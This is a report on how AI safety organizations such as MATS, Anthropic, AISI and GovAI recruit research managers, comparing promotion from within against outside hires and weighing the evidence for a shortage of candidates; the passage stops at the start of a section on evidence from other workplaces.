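# How AI safety organizations find research managers: promoting researchers or hiring from outside

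## What the post is and who can fill it

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Four kinds of organization do this research. Some AI companies have their own safety teams. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an interpretability team that tries to work out what goes on inside a trained model. Nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and FAR.AI in Berkeley run independent research groups. Governments have set up institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Training programmes such as MATS, with offices in Berkeley and London, pair people who want to enter the field with experienced researchers for a fixed term. Some organizations fit two of these descriptions. GovAI, a London nonprofit that works on AI governance, employs researchers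 and runs a fellowship.

A research manager's job is to help a group of researchers do good work and finish it. All four kinds of organization advertise for research managers, and the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours reported in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) that the posts can be hard to fill. An employer can promote a researcher or hire someone who has managed people elsewhere. The right choice depends on what the job involves, which varies a good deal between employers.

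### Why research needs managing

A group of four or five researchers can usually do without a dedicated manager, because the founder chooses the problems, reads the drafts and notices when somebody is stuck. This stops working as the group grows, because the founder has only so much attention, and many groups in this field are growing fast. When FAR.AI drew up the post in *Head of Engineering (Research)*, it wanted to go from 15 technical staff to 30 within 12 to 18 months. GovAI's 2025 *Research Manager* vacancy arose from a similar expansion, from about 15 full-time researchers to more than 25 over a year or two. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 career review from 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a nonprofit with about 40 staff that plans to have about 80 a year later.

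Training programmes have the same problem over a shorter period. GovAI's fellowship lasts three months and takes about 45 people at a time. Fellows spend two weeks choosing a project and ten weeks carrying it out, so a fellow who spends three weeks on an uninformative line of work loses almost a third of the project time. Each fellow has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or wider network, but supervisors have their own work to do. The research manager described in GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* covers what supervisors cannot. This person looks after around 15 fellows, meets each of them weekly and makes sure that each has clear goals and a timeline.

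### Line managers

A line manager is a research manager to whom employed researchers report. The manager has a say in their goals, their appraisals and who else is hired. In most recently advertised posts, someone else decides what the team studies.

Anthropic divides the work between two people. The manager in Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* shares the planning with a research lead who is an individual contributor (a researcher or engineer who manages nobody). The manager turns research ideas into concrete goals, oversees their execution, and handles careers, performance and recruitment. In another notice for the same team, *Research Manager, Interpretability*, Anthropic says it prefers to pair technical leads with team managers so that together they cover all the expertise the team needs. By default the manager handles people and projects, though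 the company has seen other splits work.

AISI made a similar division in its alignment team, which looks for ways to keep AI models from autonomously trying to cause harm. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the research. AI Security Institute's *Research Manager* (2025) describes a manager who coaches a team of complexity theorists, game theorists, learning theorists and machine learning scientists, and actively recruits more. But AISI also has line managers who set the research direction. AI Security Institute's *Workstream Lead* describes a manager who writes the research strategy for a whole area, such as cyber capability or loss of control, and manages the team that carries it out. Candidates have to present their strategic vision for a workstream at interview.

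The Center for AI Safety falls between these arrangements. Its *Research Manager* describes a manager who turns the research director's vision into priorities and holds researchers to them. The manager must also be a senior researcher who can diagnose a failing experiment, propose new experiments and subdirections, and help write the papers. At FAR.AI the post is one level higher because the head of engineering manages the leads of several research "pods", not the researchers themselves. FAR.AI expects this person to spend 90% of their time on management and discourages applicants who want to lead a research direction.

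### Fellowship research managers

A fellowship research manager works on a training programme and supports its fellows, who are not the manager's employees. A mentor, an experienced researcher who often works at another organization, directs the fellows' research. GovAI calls mentors supervisors, and MATS has also called its fellows scholars.

In *Research Manager, AI Safety*, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a Massachusetts nonprofit that runs fellowships, tells applicants that they will not set research directions or objectives, because "mentors and fellows own that." It calls the job "a facilitation role first and foremost" and measures success by what the fellows go on to achieve.

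Cameron Holmes, a research manager at MATS in London in 2025, wrote in *About my Job* that managers there occasionally supervise research themselves and have more room to do so in the extension phase after the main programme. MATS also encourages managers to bring expertise in theory, engineering, management or communication, according to its *Research Manager* (updated October 2026), so one manager may comment on a fellow's research direction while another helps with code.

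A programme can also have line managers of its own. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025) describes a post that starts with three or four research managers as direct reports. Such a team supports 20 to 64 fellows, depending on how much help the fellows and their mentors need. The senior manager appraises and develops the other managers but has no more authority than they do over a fellow's choice of research question.

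The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has a research management post that resembles the work in a fellowship, except that there are no mentors. CLR studies s-risks, the possibility of suffering on an enormous scale, and supports a group of research affiliates who choose their own questions and have no line manager. *Open Position* (2026) describes the research manager as the affiliates' main source of regular support. The manager does not supervise them or set their research direction, and CLR promises not to ask the manager to pass on anything about a researcher that the manager would not tell that researcher directly. Even the weekly meeting is optional, so the manager has to be useful enough that affiliates keep coming. CLR will judge the manager's work partly by surveying them.

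### One title, several jobs

GovAI has used the title "research manager" for two different jobs. In 2025 it wanted a research manager to be the "operational backbone" of its permanent research staff. The duties were to run onboarding, allocate mentors, track goals, support hiring rounds and help get papers through quality control and published. In early 2026 it wanted a research manager for its fellowship, to coach fellows, grade applications and help run a seminar programme. The salaries were almost the same, at £71,000 to £93,000 for the staff post and £75,000 to £95,000 for the fellowship post. Someone who has worked with large research teams but never taught might suit the first job much better than the second, while a good tutor might be better suited to the fellowship.

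The differences are wider across employers. The table lists five posts from 2025 and 2026 with the title of research manager. Anthropic's notice is an expression of interest, which the company used to collect names for a team that had no research manager vacancy at the time.

| Employer | Main duties | Who sets the research direction | Experience asked for | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Supports fellows and their mentors, gives feedback, keeps projects moving, works on the programme itself | Mentors and fellows | 2–5 years across any mix of project, research or people management, technical research, policy work and mentoring | $130,000–180,000 (Berkeley); £85,000–130,000 (London) |
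| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | 70% support for fellows, 30% running and improving the programme | Mentors and fellows | Substantial analytical work of one's own, and a record of helping others with theirs | $100,000–145,000 |
| CLR | Optional one-to-one support for affiliates, plus one or two events a week | The affiliates | Enough research judgement to ask sharp questions; prior exposure to s-risk research | £44 an hour, typically 10–20 hours a week |
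| Center for AI Safety | Solves technical problems, manages performance, sets the team's priorities, contributes to papers | The research director, with the manager proposing subdirections | Strong published research; formal management experience not essential | $170,000–260,000 |
| Anthropic | Manages execution, careers, performance and hiring | A research lead, in partnership with the manager | At least 2–5 years managing highly technical teams; a background in machine learning or a related field | $340,000–425,000 |

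MATS and Anthropic both ask for two to five years of experience. A candidate could meet MATS's requirement with technical research and some mentoring, without ever having had a direct report, but Anthropic counts only years spent managing. The Center for AI Safety sets no minimum and would choose a doctoral student who has guided others informally over a manager with weaker research instincts.

The bottom of Anthropic's pay range is nearly twice the top of MATS's range in Berkeley, and Anthropic later raised its range to between $350,000 and $500,000, before equity. Much of that gap probably reflects what AI companies pay everybody, so it is a poor guide to how hard the job is. Comparisons between nonprofits are more informative. The Center for AI Safety's lowest figure is above the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's highest, and its post requires a publication record and includes responsibility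 for other people's performance, though it is also in San Francisco, where living costs more. FAR.AI offers $200,000 to $350,000 for its head of engineering, so a nonprofit can approach Anthropic's lower figures when the job is to manage other managers.

AISI's published figures show that its alignment manager would earn between £105,000 and £145,000, depending on grade. At the lowest of the three grades, the base salary was £55,805, and an allowance for technical talent made up the rest, about half of the total. A manager without a technical background would presumably struggle to justify that allowance. AISI appears to pay nothing extra for setting the research direction, since the workstream lead's salary of £125,000 to £135,000 is the same as the alignment manager's at the equivalent grade.

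Candidates for these posts would benefit from asking the employer, before they apply, whether the researchers will report to the manager, who can stop a project, and whether the manager's name is likely to appear on papers. The employer has to answer the same questions before writing the advertisement, because who could do the job depends on the answers.

### Where research managers come from

An organization can fill a research manager post by promoting one of its own researchers or recruiting a former fellow who knows the field from a training programme. It can also hire from technology companies, universities, or nonprofits that research other subjects. This report calls managers from these last three sources "outside hires" because they come from beyond the AI safety field. They may have years of management experience, but they lack context, meaning knowledge of the field's problems,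 arguments, organizations and people.

Job advertisements understate how often organizations promote from within, because an employer that promotes someone may never advertise the post. The closest public example of promotion is the Center for AI Safety's offer to take "a great researcher we can grow into this role", which is open to researchers inside and outside the organization. The Center counts earlier work with its director or team as an advantage, which favours people it already knows.

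Former fellows are a natural source of research managers for programmes because they have worked with research managers themselves, and MATS has employed at least one of its own former fellows in the role. Other organizations include related experience in their selection criteria. CLR wants candidates with prior exposure to its subject and lists its own introductory course as one way to get it. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative includes previous involvement in AI safety programmes among its "nice to haves".

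MATS and FAR.AI are fairly explicit that people from technology companies can apply. MATS invites applications from product and project managers in engineering, and from experienced team managers, especially those with a technical or governance background. FAR.AI asks for at least three years of managing technical teams, including some time managing managers. It accepts hands-on technical experience that is rusty or from outside AI, but a candidate should be able to read one of its papers and see what might be slowing the project down. AISI's requirements for its alignment post were much narrower. AISI looked for hands-on experience with large language models, broad knowledge of existing approaches to alignment, and ideally time on a research team that had produced several breakthroughs.

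Teaching, research and administrative experience at a university can all count in a candidate's favour. GovAI values teaching experience for its fellowship because the manager helps develop and deliver seminars, and MATS regards a doctorate or similar research experience as desirable. Maite, the director of operations at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, wrote that its posts could suit people moving from research coordination, teaching or programme management. People at research nonprofits unrelated to AI have the same skills, and MATS accepts years of research management that was "not necessarily technical". 80,000 Hours also considers executive coaches plausible candidates, though a coach who has never managed a team would meet few of the requirements for a line manager's job at Anthropic or AISI.

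A person can also take both routes in turn. Holmes joined MATS as an outside hire at the start of 2025, after ten years as a technical product manager in financial services. At MATS the job grew to include managing other research managers and, according to Holmes's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpretability research. Holmes then moved to AISI as research manager for the alignment team, this time as a candidate from within the field. GovAI also has a more junior post, research management associate, for people who are not yet ready for the full one. It says in its early 2026 notice and in a later one, *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, that it will consider offering promising applicants the junior post first.

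## Why the posts are hard to fill

A post is hard to fill if a serious search, at the salary and other terms offered, finds nobody suitable for months. No AI safety organization seems to have published figures on how hard research manager posts are to fill, such as how long vacancies last or how many candidates turn down offers. The public evidence consists of interviews, a few small surveys and a count of job advertisements, and most of it covers a wider range of jobs than research management.

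### The evidence for a shortage

The clearest claim comes from Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, whose view that research management was "a substantial bottleneck" was reported by 80,000 Hours in January 2026. The short newsletter item was based on a conversation with one person and contained no figures. 80,000 Hours added that it was hearing similar things from other leaders, but did not say who or how many. Kidd is in a good position to know, because MATS employs research managers and its former fellows work across the field, but MATS also benefits if more people apply for these jobs. In October 2026, MATS was advertising for research managers again and planned to keep recruiting them for future cohorts.

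MATS has also published the most detailed interviews, which John Teichman conducted with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field. Teichman called the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and interviewed fewer people in governance than in technical research. The main finding was that technical organizations lack senior people who can supervise and mentor junior researchers. This is not quite a shortage of research managers, because a mentor has to judge whether the research is good, and many research managers leave that to someone else.

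Some of the interviewees' organizations also wanted more "amplifiers", MATS's term for people who make other researchers more productive. Amplifiers include research managers and the technical program managers found at software companies. MATS introduced the term in 2024 after surveying 31 leaders and hiring managers. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd said that organizations with roughly 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers more than any other kind of staff. Across the field, most vacancies were still for researchers who run experiments on an established agenda. Kidd expected demand for amplifiers to overtake demand for these researchers within a year or two as AI systems took over more of the technical work.

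80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, published in September 2025, drew on answers from 38 people who run organizations working on advanced AI. They had the most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. Research managers were not on this list, which is mild evidence against an acute shortage of them. The evidence is only mild because 80,000 Hours published no counts, and a leader whose organization has no such post would have no reason to mention it.

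In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours cited two surveys, one of its own and one by a grantmaker, in which organizations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations, and senior programme or people manager. A line manager of researchers could count as a senior people manager, but many fellowship research managers would be too junior. The review gives no sample sizes, and 80,000 Hours' own survey may well be the one with 38 respondents, so these are probably not three independent results.

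Job advertisements show how common research management work is, but not how hard the posts are to fill, because the counts don't reflect how long each post took to fill. The 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026, each labeled by 80,000 Hours with the main skills it required. Only 148 postings, about 4%, had both the research and the management label, compared with about 220 expected if the two labels were unrelated. AISI combined them more often than most employers, in 24 of its 215 postings. The total includes some expressions of interest and repeat advertisements, and it leaves out posts filled by promotion or private search.

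A 2026 study looked at how organizations hire "generalists", defined as people in operations, organization-building and research management. Its two interviewers approached about 20 organizations, and twelve replied. At publication, they had seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and one written response. Most participants worked in governance or on growing the field, not in technical research. The interviewers were trying to enter the field as generalists themselves, and they acknowledged that this made them more likely to see a gap. Even so, they reported that the leader of a small, established research organization did not consider hiring generalists a serious problem. That organization's most recent difficulty had been with an operations post, and a referral had solved it.

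Large companies may also have other problems. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a June 2026 interview, Rohin Shah, who leads safety research at Google DeepMind, said the team's bottleneck was getting useful safety measures into a complicated product, which called for more software engineering. Some of the larger organizations in Teichman's interviews had the capacity to grow but could not get approval for more staff.

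Surveys might also miss a real shortage. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of published material on hiring, points out that a researcher may step into a leadership job out of duty when nobody else is available. This fills the vacancy, but the organization loses some research and may gain a reluctant manager. The same can happen with research managers. One participant in the generalist study described researchers who had moved into management for this reason and were learning to lead people from external courses and AI tools.

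Many of the articles that mention the shortage of research managers trace back to Kidd. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026), by a former research manager on a training programme, cites only Kidd for its claim that the field is short of research managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* calls them particularly hard to find, but warns that everything outside its section on grantmaking relies heavily on Kidd and MATS. Kidd was also among those who gave feedback on its draft.

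There is fairly good evidence that AI safety organizations want more experienced managers who know the field than they can find. The evidence that research managers in particular are scarce comes from only a few people, mostly at MATS. They are probably right about training programmes and about technical organizations that are becoming too large for the founder to manage everybody. A small organization with a good network may never notice a shortage.

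### Several scarce qualities in one person

Employers often want a research manager who has managed people, knows AI safety and reasons well about research. Each of these qualifications is fairly common on its own. Kidd compared finding a good people manager with enough research experience to hitting "two bullseyes".

An invented example shows how quickly the numbers fall. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a post. Of these, 20% have managed a team, 10% have context and 30% reason well enough for the job. If the three traits are independent, having one of them makes a person no more or less likely to have the others, and the number of applicants with all three is:

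1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 6

An employer can find a post very hard to fill even though it rejects most applicants. It has to turn down 994 people here, and the remaining six may have other offers or be unwilling to move to Berkeley or London.

The traits are unlikely to be independent, because people with context tend to be young. The median MATS fellow is 27, according to Kidd, and few people of that age have managed a team for long. The 80,000 Hours career review notes that experienced managers are usually further into their careers and have less time for courses, conferences and reading. If 3% of the managers in the example have context, instead of 10%, only six of the 200 have it, and about two of those six also reason well enough.

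The example also shows how much each requirement shrinks the pool. An employer willing to teach a new hire context would have 60 candidates instead of six. One willing to take someone who has never managed would have 30, and one that dropped the reasoning requirement would have 20. These figures depend on the percentages, but requiring context is likely to shrink the pool most wherever context is the rarest trait. Employers disagree about how much context a research manager needs.

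Some employers make the combination rarer than it has to be. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), by the same team as the generalist study, draws on 25 more interviews. Five interviewees from outside the field described advertised jobs that seemed to combine several distinct functions, based on whatever the organization needed done. Employers can avoid this by dividing the work, as Anthropic does by pairing a research lead with a manager. Kidd said that Google separates research managers from people managers and that MATS tries to do something similar with mentors and research managers.

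A long list of requirements is a much better explanation for some posts than for others. The senior research manager post at MATS requires at least three years of management and at least two in a technical industry, which rules out most young researchers. The ordinary research manager post at MATS is far less restrictive, and even strong applicants are expected to have deep experience in only one area. If MATS also struggles to fill that post, the requirements cannot be the whole reason.

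### People who would rather do research

Most people who come to AI safety because they worry about the risks want to work on those risks directly. Kidd gave this as a reason for the shortage. Similarly, an expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to recruit than researchers because fewer people were interested. Management can look like a step away from the problem, even when a good manager would help more than another researcher.

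The job also suits a particular kind of person. *Advice for budding research managers*, written by someone six months into the work, describes enjoying helping others as the most important quality and the hardest to learn. Someone who mainly wants to do research may find the job frustrating, though wanting to do research is not in itself a disadvantage.

Researchers also have practical reasons to hesitate. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* argues that three months as a research manager can help a research career, but it acknowledges that managers make no progress on their own research agenda, may lose momentum on existing projects, and can find managing people emotionally tiring. It advises researchers who have not yet published a first-author paper to do so before trying management. This is sensible advice for an individual, but if everyone followed it, the only researchers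 available for management would be those who had already begun to succeed at research.

MATS's experience suggests that the preference is strong. In a February 2026 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd said that relatively few former MATS fellows had gone into amplifier jobs, but gave no number. One exception was Claire Short, who joined MATS itself as a research manager. However, MATS selects its fellows for research ability, so they were always more likely than most people to choose research.

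### Status and pay

In most companies, a promotion into management brings more money and prestige to make up for the extra responsibility. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that the reverse is true in this field, where the leader of a successful organization may get little that a good technical researcher does not. The argument is about leaders and founders, but it also applies to research managers. A researcher's name goes on papers that people outside the organization can read and cite, but hardly anyone else will know when a research manager helps a colleague drop a bad experiment two weeks earlier.

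Jacob Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, described how people look disappointed when someone says they work in operations. Haimes thought this stigma kept technically trained people from applying for jobs they would do well. Kidd was less convinced, because MATS had hired only 2–3% of recent applicants for its operations jobs and had enough qualified ones. Kidd also thought operations and amplifier jobs were different enough that evidence about one is of little use in judging the other. An amplifier needs more technical knowledge, and so has a better chance of getting a research job instead.

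Low pay is a weaker explanation. Anthropic pays research managers well, and the Center for AI Safety and MATS pay well for nonprofits. But an experienced engineering manager at a large technology company may earn more than a nonprofit offers, and 80,000 Hours lists this among the drawbacks of management jobs in the field. Comparing managers and researchers with similar experience at the same organization would better test whether pay favours researchers, but published salary ranges seldom allow that.

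An experienced person who takes one of these posts also gives up more than money. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* draws on interviews with senior people in AI assurance, the work of checking that AI systems behave as their developers intend. It argues that investors and large foundations attract senior people with several years of job security, real authority and competitive pay, while the organizations they fund often struggle to offer any of these. A research manager who is on a one-year grant and cannot stop a failing project lacks both job security and real authority, whatever the salary.

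### What training programmes produce

People usually enter AI safety research through a fellowship, and nearly all fellowships train researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026. Only about seven fellowships, with around 300 places in total that year, trained people for other roles. Those roles included operations, communications and fieldbuilding (attracting people to the field and helping them find work in it), so only a fraction of the places prepared anyone to manage researchers.

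Fellowships favour research over management more heavily than employers do. On the 80,000 Hours job board, three times as many postings required research skills as required management, while research fellowships had roughly seven or eight times as many places as other fellowships. The comparison is rough, since the postings cover three years and some required both skills. It also leaves out the many managers who learned the job in other industries. But it suggests programmes are training too few managers even for the jobs employers advertise.

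A research fellowship gives a newcomer skills, a paper, a reference from a mentor whom employers know, and several months of conversations with people in the field. Aspiring research managers have no equivalent way to show what they can do. Kidd said there was no clear mechanism for producing amplifiers, and that even founders of new organizations had more programmes to choose from.

Research fellowships could also train managers. They already bring together people who know the field, some of whom will turn out to be better at helping their colleagues than at running experiments. But the programmes select for research ability, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Kidd explained that MATS deliberately chooses the people who can become research leads soonest, not those who would gain most from the programme. This is a reasonable way to produce research leads, some of whom will later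 supervise others, but it probably excludes someone with ordinary research ability who is unusually good with people.

New programmes have started to appear. The Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists in Berkeley, advertised 15 to 30 places for the summer of 2026, a small number compared with 2,000 research fellows. Residents design their own projects, such as conferences and recruitment schemes, so few are likely to spend those months managing a research team.

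### Too few supervisors to train more

A shortage of supervisors tends to sustain itself. Teichman's interviewees explained that a senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of junior ones before the quality suffers. An organization with too few senior researchers therefore hires people who need little supervision, even when it has money for more staff. This makes it harder for junior researchers to get in, so fewer gain the experience to supervise others a few years later.

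Fast growth makes this worse. In a hypothetical organization of 50 researchers, ten supervise four junior colleagues each, and one in ten junior researchers becomes ready to supervise every year. After a year there are 14 supervisors. If the organization has doubled to 100 people, each supervisor has about six junior colleagues. If it doubles again the next year, each has nearly eight. To keep the number at four without hiring supervisors from elsewhere, the organization could grow only to 70 people in the first year.

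In January 2026 Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was growing even faster, tripling in size every year. Kidd also said that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and believed that one person on Anthropic's team had 18. When managers already have so many reports, an employer has to ask whether a new researcher is worth the extra management work and could soon take on some of it. Many people who have retrained for AI safety cannot offer that, which is one reason they fail to find jobs in a field where people complain of a shortage.

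Most of the evidence for this loop comes from MATS, but the leader of a grantmaking team has described the same limit outside research. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, they wrote that people straight out of university had done very well on the team, but that it could hire only so many of them before it needed more experienced managers.

Research managers can help break the loop. If they take over the parts of supervision that require no special research ability, senior researchers have more time for technical questions and can support more people. A shortage of supervisors therefore makes research managers more valuable, but it also makes them harder to find inside the field, because the people who have already supervised researchers are the same senior researchers every organization is short of. Outside hires learned to manage elsewhere, so the loop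 does not limit their supply in the same way.

### Whether employers screen too narrowly

Some people in the field doubt that suitable candidates are scarce and think employers turn away people who could do the job. *New talent is coming to AI safety* has the most evidence for this, from interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organization received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Another routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to go forward. Yet interviewees also described posts that stayed open for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

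The way employers judge applicants may explain part of this. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they used its vocabulary. An experienced manager could care a great deal about AI risk and still do badly on such questions. In the invented example above, an application form that screened out half the people with context would leave only three of the six, and the employer would think suitable candidates were scarce.

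But the same interviews also suggest that a large pile of good-looking applications may contain few good candidates. Recruiters met applicants who could not talk about the experience on their own résumés, and AI tools had made it easy to tailor an application to any job. One organization found that candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. This result also suggests that employers who select on backgrounds are probably rejecting some of the right people.

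People with bad experiences were more likely to take part in the study, because most of the professionals came forward after reading the first article, which was about how hard it is for generalists to enter the field. The study is also limited because the jobs were mainly in operations and similar work. A research manager may need more context than a special projects manager. If so, the same screening would be less of a mistake.

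Applicant numbers cannot show why the posts are hard to fill. People who run training programmes report that vacancies outside research often attract hundreds of applications, of which between zero and five meet the core requirements of mission commitment, context and general competence. This could be because good candidates are rare, because the requirements are too strict, or because the application form is bad at identifying who meets them.

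Organizations may also screen strictly because they have few supervisors. They have nobody to spare for a new manager who needs a lot of help, and a bad hire would take up time they do not have, so they prefer a known candidate with a trusted reference to a stranger who may be better. This caution is reasonable for each organization, but it leaves the field with fewer people who have managed researchers.

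Rejected applicants would provide the most useful evidence. An employer could put some applicants who failed the first screen only for lack of context through the later stages anyway, without telling assessors which ones they were. If they did about as well as the other candidates, the first screen was too narrow. If they did clearly worse, suitable candidates really were scarce, at least for that post. Employers could also check how rejected candidates did at other AI safety organizations that hired them. A year of good work as a research manager there would be strong evidence that the first employer had made a mistake.

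An employer should also check whether its offer is the problem. If the best candidates withdraw or decline, less strict screening will not help much, but a higher salary, a longer contract or more authority might. Records of where and why each candidate dropped out would help show which problem an employer has. They take little effort to keep, and if several organizations pooled theirs, the field would have better evidence about the shortage than any survey so far has provided.

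## How much research expertise the post requires

An employer that requires too much research expertise turns away people who could do the job, but if it requires too little, it may hire a manager whose researchers soon stop asking for advice. The requirement also largely determines whether to promote or hire from outside, because a promoted researcher already has the expertise, while an outside hire has to learn it or rely on colleagues for it.

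Research expertise includes several things, and people often have only some of them. Research experience, in any subject, teaches a person how projects go wrong. Technical knowledge means understanding the team's methods, such as training language models or proving theorems. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Context, which outside hires lack, also counts. A physicist may have plenty of research experience but no context, and a policy adviser who has followed the field for years may have little besides context. People who disagree about research managers often have different kinds of expertise in mind.

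### The disagreement inside the field

80,000 Hours argues that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all do the job very well. But it still expects some familiarity with AI safety research.

Research managers at MATS set a higher bar when they described their work to potential applicants. They agreed that a manager needs above all to enjoy working with people, but added that a manager "can't simply be friendly and supportive without any technical background", because giving fellows useful feedback on their research takes relevant knowledge and some research experience. Many of their colleagues have advanced degrees in computer science, physics or applied mathematics. One of them, Jeffrey Heninger, worked on nuclear fusion and taught physics to undergraduates before moving into AI safety.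 An executive coach who had never done research would probably meet 80,000 Hours' requirements but not those of MATS.

Cameron Holmes, who came to MATS from product management, considers context more important than technical knowledge. In *About my Job*, Holmes says a manager can often help by discussing a project in the abstract and asking the fellow about priorities, collaborators and uncertainties. When a reader asked what aspiring managers should check about themselves, Holmes answered that they should look for a broad understanding of the research landscape and an interest in keeping up with it. MATS managers have compared their strengths by dividing 15 points between four parts of the job. Holmes gave six to people management, four to research supervision, three to project management and two to life coaching, but other managers divided theirs very differently.

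Participants in the 2026 interview study on generalists disagreed about whether research managers need a research background. One thought that even a strong project manager would struggle without context from research or something close to it. Another thought that a newcomer could pick up the context in weeks, so seniority mattered more. One senior professional in the study had no AI safety experience and learned enough within weeks to make a large difference. But that person's job was to deal with outside institutions, so the case is weak evidence about someone who has to discuss experiments.

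A commenter on the study doubted that weeks would be enough without a lot of individual mentoring, and doubted that any organization provided it. The commenter was mainly worried about strategy. People in the field see the world in very different ways, and a newcomer who has reduced each view to a few bullet points may wrongly believe they understand it. An employer could keep such a hire out of strategic decisions, but would then have to limit their chances of promotion. The commenter said they had little management experience.

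Both sides could be right, because some kinds of context may take much longer to learn than others. A capable person can learn in a few weeks which organizations work on interpretability and why they think it matters. Judging whether a particular interpretability project is likely to reduce any risk is much harder, and probably requires enough time in the field to have seen similar projects fail. Nobody seems to have measured how long either takes.

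*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* reports that employers filling leadership positions mostly wanted skills in management combined with operations, strategy or policy, and cared much less about research and technical skills. But many of those positions do not involve supervising research, so the finding does not establish how much research expertise a research manager needs.

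### What each task requires

Judging a research direction takes the most expertise. The manager has to decide whether the team can answer the question and whether the answer would make AI safer, which requires technical knowledge, research taste and context. Management experience alone may not help much. Stanford University's business school described research by Berg on how well people in the circus industry predicted the success of new acts (Stanford GSB, 2016). People who created acts were the best judges of acts other than their own. The managers who chose acts for shows were usually worse. Judging research differs from judging circus acts, but the result suggests that a manager who no longer does research should ask other researchers before approving or stopping a project.

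An experiment is uninformative if the researcher would probably see the same result whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose a researcher gives a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true. If the expected result would appear 80% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 20% of the time when it is false, then seeing that result raises the probability to:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

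If a result would appear 80% of the time whether or not the hypothesis is true, a hypothesis that started at 50% probability stays at 50%, and the researcher has learned nothing about it. A manager with no technical knowledge can ask how likely the result would be if the hypothesis were false, and a researcher who has not thought about this will often discover the problem while answering. But noticing a wrong answer takes technical knowledge. For example, a researcher may believe that only a model with real mathematical ability could solve a set of test problems, when the problems and their solutions were in the model's training data.

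The manager also has to be willing to push back. Holmes found this hard, and warned that giving a fellow too much support and too little criticism early in a project can steer them towards uninformative experiments.

Planning requires much less research expertise. The manager divides the work into steps, agrees deadlines and notices when they slip. Researchers can estimate how long an experiment will take, and an experienced project manager may be better than they are at noticing that their estimates are always too short. A newcomer won't know the team's normal pace, but should learn it over one or two projects.

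Settling conflicts mostly takes skill with people, along with some knowledge of research customs. If two researchers both want to be first author of a paper, for example, the manager has to know that first place usually goes to whoever did most of the work and that it matters a great deal for getting the next job. A newcomer can learn this in an afternoon. But if the researchers disagree about whether a result is real, a manager without technical knowledge will need somebody else to decide.

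Appraising researchers is harder than appraising most employees because good research often fails. A researcher who has published nothing for a year may have tackled a difficult problem sensibly and ruled out several approaches, or may have made a series of bad choices. A manager without technical knowledge will struggle to tell these apart. Such a manager can judge whether the researcher is reliable and helps colleagues, but needs a senior researcher's opinion on the quality of the work.

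Representing the team depends more on knowing the context of its work than on technical depth. A manager who asks for a larger computing budget has to explain why the work matters, who else is doing it and what the team would do differently. This knowledge also helps with recruitment, since good candidates ask the same questions.

### Line managers and fellowship research managers

Both kinds of research manager do most of these tasks, but with different amounts of authority and help.

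| Task | Line manager | Fellowship research manager |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a research direction | Chooses it, or advises a research lead who does | Questions it; the mentor and fellow choose |
| Spotting an uninformative experiment | May be the last person to look before the team spends the money | Asks the questions; the mentor can check the answers |
| Planning | Divides people and computing between projects, often over years | Helps each fellow finish within a fixed term |
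| Settling conflict | Can usually impose a decision | Mediates between fellow and mentor, without authority over either |
| Appraising people | Influences pay, promotion and dismissal | Gives informal feedback and may help select fellows |
| Representing the team | Speaks to senior management, funders and candidates | Speaks for fellows within the programme and introduces them to collaborators |

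A line manager who sets the research direction needs all four kinds of expertise. If a research lead sets it, the manager needs less research taste, but still needs a fair amount of technical knowledge to appraise researchers. A manager who only repeats the lead's opinion of a researcher cannot explain it to that researcher or notice when it is unfair.

Technical depth is also more useful to a line manager because the team usually works on a few related problems. A fellowship research manager often follows several unrelated projects at once and can't be an expert in all of them, so broad knowledge of the field is more practical.

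Fellows also need different things from a manager. Heninger found that some want to discuss the details of their research, some need help with scheduling, and others most need to talk about how they are coping with an intense programme. A programme with several managers can match them to fellows accordingly, so it can employ one who is excellent with people but weaker on research. A programme with only one manager needs someone who can do a bit of everything.

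Even so, programmes usually want some research experience. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which leaves research direction to mentors and fellows, wanted managers with experience in technical research and in governance and policy research. Someone who has done research knows what it is like to be stuck and can more easily tell whether a fellow needs encouragement or a different project.

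### Evidence from scientists and their supervisors

No published study seems to have compared AI safety research managers with different amounts of expertise. The studies of other workplaces described below did not assign managers to teams at random, so the correlations they found may exist because expert managers improve teams, because good teams find it easier to attract expert managers, or both.

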